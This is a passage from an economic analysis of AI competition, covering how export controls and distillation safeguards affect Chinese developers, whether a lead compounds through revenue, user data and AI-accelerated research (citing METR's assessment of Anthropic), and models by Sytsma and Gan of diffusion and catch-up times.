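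Outsiders could use data on Chinese models to distinguish a shortage of chips from a shortage of good training data. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so outsiders can see how many parameters they have and, when the developer discloses the amount of training text, estimate the compute used to train them. If training runs stopped growing after February 2027, that would suggest a shortage of chips. If they kept growing but improved the models less than before, the loss of American models' outputs as training data would be a better explanation.

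Comparing developers would also help separate the effect of the November rule from that of the safeguards. The rule should hurt a company that rented most of its chips abroad more than one with its own chips in China, while the safeguards should hurt the companies that distilled most. Moonshot seems to have relied heavily on both rented chips abroad and distillation, so its results alone won't be enough to separate the two effects. DeepSeek may be more useful, because Anthropic attributed far fewer exchanges to it than to Moonshot or MiniMax. If Mistral and Meta, which can still buy American chips, fell behind by as much as the Chinese developers did, the frontier may simply have sped up, and the controls would probably not be the main cause.

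Beijing could provide the best test by releasing the H200s in Hong Kong. Chinese companies would suddenly gain about 600,000 H100-equivalents, while American safeguards against distillation stayed in place. If their next models closed much of the gap, a lack of chips would probably have been holding them back.

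## Does a lead in AI grow by itself?

The estimates of the cost of delay have so far taken the leaders' growth as given. But being ahead might speed up that growth, because it gives the leaders revenue, user data and better AI to help with research. If this effect is strong enough, an entrant could spend sensibly and copy well but still fall further behind every year.

### Sunk costs and the advantages of backwardness

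The economist John Sutton explained why the cost of being among an industry's leaders can rise with the size of the market. *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) deals with costs that a company can't recover if it leaves an industry. Technology fixes some of these costs, such as that of building the smallest efficient factory. Others are endogenous, meaning that companies choose how much to spend, usually on advertising or research, to win customers from one another.

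In a simple version of Sutton's model, customers spend S a year, and N identical companies each earn S ÷ N² before paying their sunk costs. If entry has a fixed price F, companies keep arriving until their earnings only just cover it:

N = √(S ÷ F)

A market four times as large then has room for twice as many companies. The result is different if companies can pay for better quality. Suppose that developing a product of quality u costs u^b. The number of companies then satisfies

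(N − 1)² ÷ N = b ÷ 2

and the size of the market no longer matters. With b = 3, so that doubling quality costs eight times as much, there is room for about three companies, each spending about a tenth of the market's revenue on quality. If the market grows fourfold, there are still about three, and each spends four times as much.

Sutton checked the theory against 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Where companies advertised heavily, a few of them kept a large share of even the biggest markets.

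Frontier AI looks similar, with a handful of leaders whose compute spending has grown three- to fourfold a year alongside their revenue. But the theory only limits how many companies can stay at the top, without protecting any particular one, and Anthropic joined the leaders by spending as they did. Sutton also found exceptions. Makers of flowmeters, which measure the flow of liquids and gases, spend a lot on research, but there are many of them because different uses need different meters. A single language model serves almost every use, so AI companies have fewer niches.

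Alexander Gerschenkron, an economic historian, described the opposite effect in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1952). Countries that industrialized late tended to grow faster once they started, because they could borrow technology that others had spent decades developing and skip its early versions. German blast furnaces overtook English ones, and by the early 1900s the newest furnaces in southern Russia were overtaking the German ones.

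Backwardness alone gave late industrializers no advantage. They had to start with large modern plants, which took more capital than their merchants could supply. Investment banks provided the capital in Germany, and the state provided it in Russia. China's guidance funds and Europe's gigafactories have a similar purpose. But the latecomers Gerschenkron studied could generally buy the best foreign machinery, whereas China can't buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines at any price.

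### Revenue pays for compute

In the simplest feedback loop, a better model attracts more customers, whose payments buy the compute for the next one. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Most of the acceleration came from Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- to fourfold.

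Anthropic's growth has since slowed, but at its third-quarter rate of 47 percent, it would still grow 4.7-fold in a year, slightly faster than its compute spending has been growing.

A model doesn't earn a premium for long, however. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote in June 2026 that developers recover much of a frontier model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink (quoted in Willison, 2026). Ball was objecting to government restrictions on access to new models. If that period lasts six months, each week of delay uses up about 4 percent of it.

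A leader can keep charging extra by releasing models often, even if followers soon match each one. OpenAI brought out two leading models four weeks apart in early 2026, months before any Chinese model matched either. Customers who wanted the best model therefore always had one to pay extra for, though no single model led for long. The loop depends on how long followers take to catch up. If they cut that time from six months to three, the leader would have half as long to earn back each model's cost.

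Even a small lead seems to bring in much more revenue. The leading Chinese developers are only about half a year behind, but together they earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Lower prices and open weights explain part of the difference.

Companies can also pay for compute with money from outside AI sales. Google and Meta can use their advertising revenue, and investors lend against expected sales. OpenAI had far more revenue than Anthropic in 2023, but Anthropic nearly closed the gap in compute spending within three years. If revenue strongly reinforced a lead, OpenAI would have stayed well ahead. Revenue seems to help the company with the best current product more than the company that entered first.

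### Users supply data

The company that owns a popular model also collects a record of what people ask, which answers they reject and where the model fails. Training on that record could improve the model, which could attract more users. The most useful records probably come from long tasks inside companies, because little of that work appears on the public internet.

How much an extra user adds is doubtful. In Google DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla experiments, which measured how language models improve with size and data, the part of the prediction error caused by limited data shrank in proportion to

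D^(−0.28)

where D is the amount of training text. Doubling the data removed about 18 percent of that error, and ten times as much data removed a little under half. User records are not the same as ordinary text, and a small amount of the right kind can be worth more. But if their value falls off at all similarly, a company with ten times as many users gets much less than ten times the benefit.

The companies with the most users don't have the best models. ByteDance and Meta both reach huge numbers of people, but neither leads the Epoch Capabilities Index. Developers also have substitutes for user data, such as synthetic examples, paid experts, distillation and tasks with checkable answers.

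This loop could become more important if progress came to depend on work that nobody can check automatically, such as managing a project for months. A follower without customers would then struggle to learn what good work looks like.

### AI speeds up AI research

The loop that worries researchers most is the use of AI to develop better AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the rise is more informative than the exact percentage. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling about every month.

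Using AI more doesn't necessarily speed up progress. The best outside evidence on whether it does comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

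The published figure is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the rate at which scores had risen since October 2025 with the rate before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
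| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR is less certain than the confidence interval implies, and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It offers two explanations for the lower result across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do.

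Some of the acceleration is visible only from inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise the same pace as before. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.) Including recent unreleased models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9.

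METR's estimate also depends on its baseline period. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fitted three of four measures best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so more than half of METR's baseline period came before it. If Anthropic had gained 6 points a year before that date and 14 points a year since, it would average about 9 points a year over the baseline period and would appear to speed up 1.5-fold in October 2025, even though nothing changed then. METR lists an unusually slow earlier period as one reason its estimate could be too high.

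Public scores are a reason for some caution about claims that AI progress has sped up. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 15 points a year, only slightly faster than the earlier trend for reasoning models. If the pace of progress has doubled since 2025, most of the speedup was still internal to AI companies in September 2026 or was mainly at Anthropic.

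### How much of the speedup is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR took no payment. One member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

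Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, worked out what a doubling would imply for researchers. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains, better methods are only one source of progress, and training compute is the other. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as people. If labor and experiment compute matter equally,

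pace of improvement in methods = √labor × √experiment compute

so researchers would have to get four to nine times as much done with the same number of chips. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Cotra therefore puts the necessary speedup today at around tenfold, close to the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's staff informally report.

One benchmark trend is weak evidence for a tenfold speedup. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company whose researchers work faster has good reason to give them more chips too. Tadepalli models the rate at which methods improve with an exponent of 0.55 on labor and 0.45 on research compute. If methods are improving 2.5 times as fast and research compute hasn't grown unusually, labor must have become 5.3 times as productive. But if compute rose in step with labor, each needed to rise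 only 2.5-fold. Splitting METR's 80 percent in the same proportions attributes 44 percent to AI itself, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

Tadepalli's version is discouraging for a late entrant in a different way. AI models that do research are useful only if they have chips for their experiments, and the leaders have the most chips. A follower could rent a leader's public model for research, where the leader allows that, but it would still run fewer experiments. It would also have an older model than the leader's own staff, who can use new models before their release.

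Even a short lag can matter a lot while the use of AI is growing this fast. In August 2026, AI led 26 percent of Anthropic's research. It would have led less than 1 percent of the research at a follower whose best model was six months behind, even if the follower used that model as well as Anthropic uses its own.

The loop may still run into limits. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the details. It is also uncertain how far gains on benchmarks carry over to open-ended work. Anthropic said on November 10 that it had reached its own threshold for dramatic AI-driven acceleration, but it based this on the models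 it expects rather than those it has.

### The argument for a compounding lead

These loops can reinforce one another. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, models a leading and a following economy to study when a temporary lead becomes permanent. The model tracks the gap between the two economies in AI quality, in how widely they use AI and in how much hardware they have to run it.

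When hardware is plentiful, the core of the model is a pair of equations. If x is the gap in quality and z is the gap in use, then

change in x per year = β × z − c × x

change in z per year = ρ × x − d × z

Here β is how much wider use improves the technology, and ρ is how much better technology increases use. The terms with c and d pull the economies back together, as knowledge spreads and the leader runs out of new uses. The lead grows by itself if

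β × ρ > c × d

so it can compound even when knowledge leaks steadily to the follower. It also compounds if better AI speeds up research by more than the leaks slow the lead down, which makes c negative. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion.

Past the threshold, the lead can still grow slowly. Suppose c and d are both 0.14, so that each gap would halve in about five years if left alone. If β and ρ are 0.15, the lead compounds at 1 percent a year and takes 70 years to double. If they are 0.30, it compounds at 16 percent a year and doubles in a little over four years.

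A shortage of chips could also help a lead reinforce itself. The shortage holds the leader back at first, but the leader earns more than its rivals and can invest more in new capacity. If it invests quickly enough, the shortage ends up protecting its position. Long-term contracts for memory and the leaders' advance purchases of compute are early examples of how this might happen.

Sytsma ran 4,000 combinations of assumptions. In 40 to 60 percent of them, the leader ended with 100 times the follower's income and a lead that was still growing, according to Sytsma's summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*. Of those cases, 96 percent involved AI that speeds up its own development. Only 82 runs reached this outcome through use and investment alone, nearly always through hardware. A feedback loop based only on user data almost never led to it. The median time to reach it was about 10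 years when AI improved itself and 14.5 years otherwise.

These percentages depend on the ranges of values Sytsma chose, especially on how often those ranges let AI speed up research faster than knowledge spreads, so they are not probabilities. The model also measures national income rather than the quality of AI models, and assumes that AI can replace human labor completely. The results are still a useful warning about delay. When the follower waited until the income gap had reached fivefold before trying to slow the leader's progress and expansion, it still prevented over 90 percent of the extreme outcomes that came from use and investment, but only 12 percent of those that came from self-improving AI.

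### The case for convergence

Technological leads have usually eroded. Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery to itself, and the United States lost its early dominance in semiconductors. The main reason is that a follower that is further behind has more to copy, and this applies to AI as well. Sytsma accepts that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the lead would grow very large but not without limit.

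The record since 2023 is encouraging for followers. Chinese developers have not fallen further behind, even though they have been persistently short of compute and AI was supposedly speeding up research at Anthropic for most of a year. The leading developers have also overtaken one another. On measures with an upper limit, such as those in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, even a much richer leader eventually has no room left to improve.

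The best reply is that past leaders moved at about the same speed as everyone else. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* considers a leader whose economy grows faster the larger it gets, so an early advantage becomes a rising share of the world economy without any hostile act. A comment on the essay adds that leaks, spying and ordinary imitation happen at a human pace. If AI let one country progress 100 times as fast as normal, its ideas wouldn't spread to other countries 100 times as fast.

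Whether a lead grows depends on how quickly it helps the leader advance further, compared with how quickly knowledge spreads to followers. Nobody has measured either rate well, but a model of a follower shows how each would affect the lead.

### Catching a leader that stops

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies whether the United States and China could agree to pause frontier AI. The paper needs to know how long a country that paused would stay ahead of one that secretly carried on, so it separates a follower's progress into two parts:

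follower's speed = own research + δ × gap

The term with δ represents diffusion, which covers everything the follower learns from the leader. Each month it closes a fixed share of the remaining gap.

Gan starts with a follower six months behind that needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. It needs more than six because the leader leaves less and less to copy as the gap closes, and the last stretch depends on the follower's own slower research. If the speeds stay constant apart from this,

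catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. A lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 give a u of about 3.9, so the follower gets about 80 percent of its initial progress from the leader. In the full model, where both sides' compute grows and better AI speeds up research, the share is 81 percent and diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap a month.

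The next table shows how the catch-up time changes in the full model. The result for the case with no diffusion and no change in the follower's own research comes from putting Gan's numbers into one of the paper's formulas.

| Follower, starting six months behind | Months to catch a leader that stops |
|---|---|
| Main case | 12.0 |
| Own research 25 percent slower | 13.5 |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 |
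| No diffusion, own research unchanged | about 20 |
| No diffusion, own research fast enough to have kept pace | 6.0 |
| No diffusion, as much compute as the leader | 4.4 |

Cutting off diffusion therefore delays a follower that depends on it by about eight months. If the leader stopped, a follower with the same six-month lag that had kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in half the usual time, which makes it far more dangerous to the leader.

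Gan derived the 81 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from measurements. It is the share that would make the scenario's six- and 12-month figures consistent. With a lag of four months instead of six, the simple formula gives 94 percent, and with a lag of eight months it gives 58 percent.

The follower in Gan's model is also weaker than real ones seem to be. Its own research moves at 13 percent of the leader's speed. The model assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the leader could match that pace with 1.7 percent of its compute. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good researchers would move at about 32 percent of the leader's speed. Diffusion would then provide a little over half of the developer's progress, and it would take eight or nine months to catch up with a leader that had stopped.

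Waiting helps a follower when the leader is not advancing. If both sides agree to pause, chips keep accumulating, and a follower that breaks the agreement after two years needs 5.7 months to catch up instead of 12.

### Following a leader that keeps going

Real leaders don't stop, and the same model shows what happens when they continue. If the leader advances at a steady speed v and the follower's own research at speed a, the gap moves toward

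(v − a) ÷ δ

and then stops growing. The table applies this to a follower that is 7 ECI points behind and keeping pace with a leader that gains 14 points a year. It uses the simple version of the model, in which diffusion closes about 13 percent of the gap a month and the follower would gain only about 3 points a year by itself.

| Leader's pace (points a year) | Diffusion | Gap in the long run | Lag in the long run |
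|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | As now | 7 points | 6 months |
| 28 | As now | 16 points | 7 months |
| 14 | Halved | 14 points | 12 months |
| 28 | Halved | 32 points | 14 months |
| 14 | None | Grows by 11 points a year | Keeps growing |

If AI doubled the leader's pace and nothing else changed, the gap in capability would more than double, but the lag would grow by only about a month. As long as the leader's speed was steady, the lag would never exceed 1 ÷ δ, or about seven and a half months, however fast the leader went. The commenter's objection still holds, because a lag of seven months behind a leader moving 100 times as fast as today would mean an enormous gap in capability. A stable lag in months is therefore weak evidence that followers are keeping up in capability.

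Halving diffusion changes the lag far more than doubling the leader's pace does. If leaders blocked distillation effectively, kept their methods secret and held back their best models, they could leave followers a year behind without improving faster. Followers would probably respond by doing more research of their own, which would shorten the lag again but cost them more.

The gap can grow without limit while diffusion continues only if the leader keeps accelerating. A lead causes that acceleration by itself only if each point of lead adds more to the leader's speed than diffusion takes away. Gan and Sytsma assume very different rates of diffusion in their examples. Gan's rate of 10.6 percent a month would by itself halve a gap in six and a half months, whereas Sytsma's illustration uses a half-life of about five years. These are different kinds of gap, because Gan models the best AI available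 to each country and Sytsma models the technology its whole economy uses. But a feedback loop strong enough to overcome diffusion in Sytsma's example could be nine times too weak in Gan's.

Chinese developers appear to have followed each advance in AI models since 2023 within months rather than years. Factories, power supplies and chip production spread far more slowly. If a lead compounds, it is therefore more likely to do so through the leaders' hardware, or through unreleased models that followers can't learn from, than through the quality of released models.
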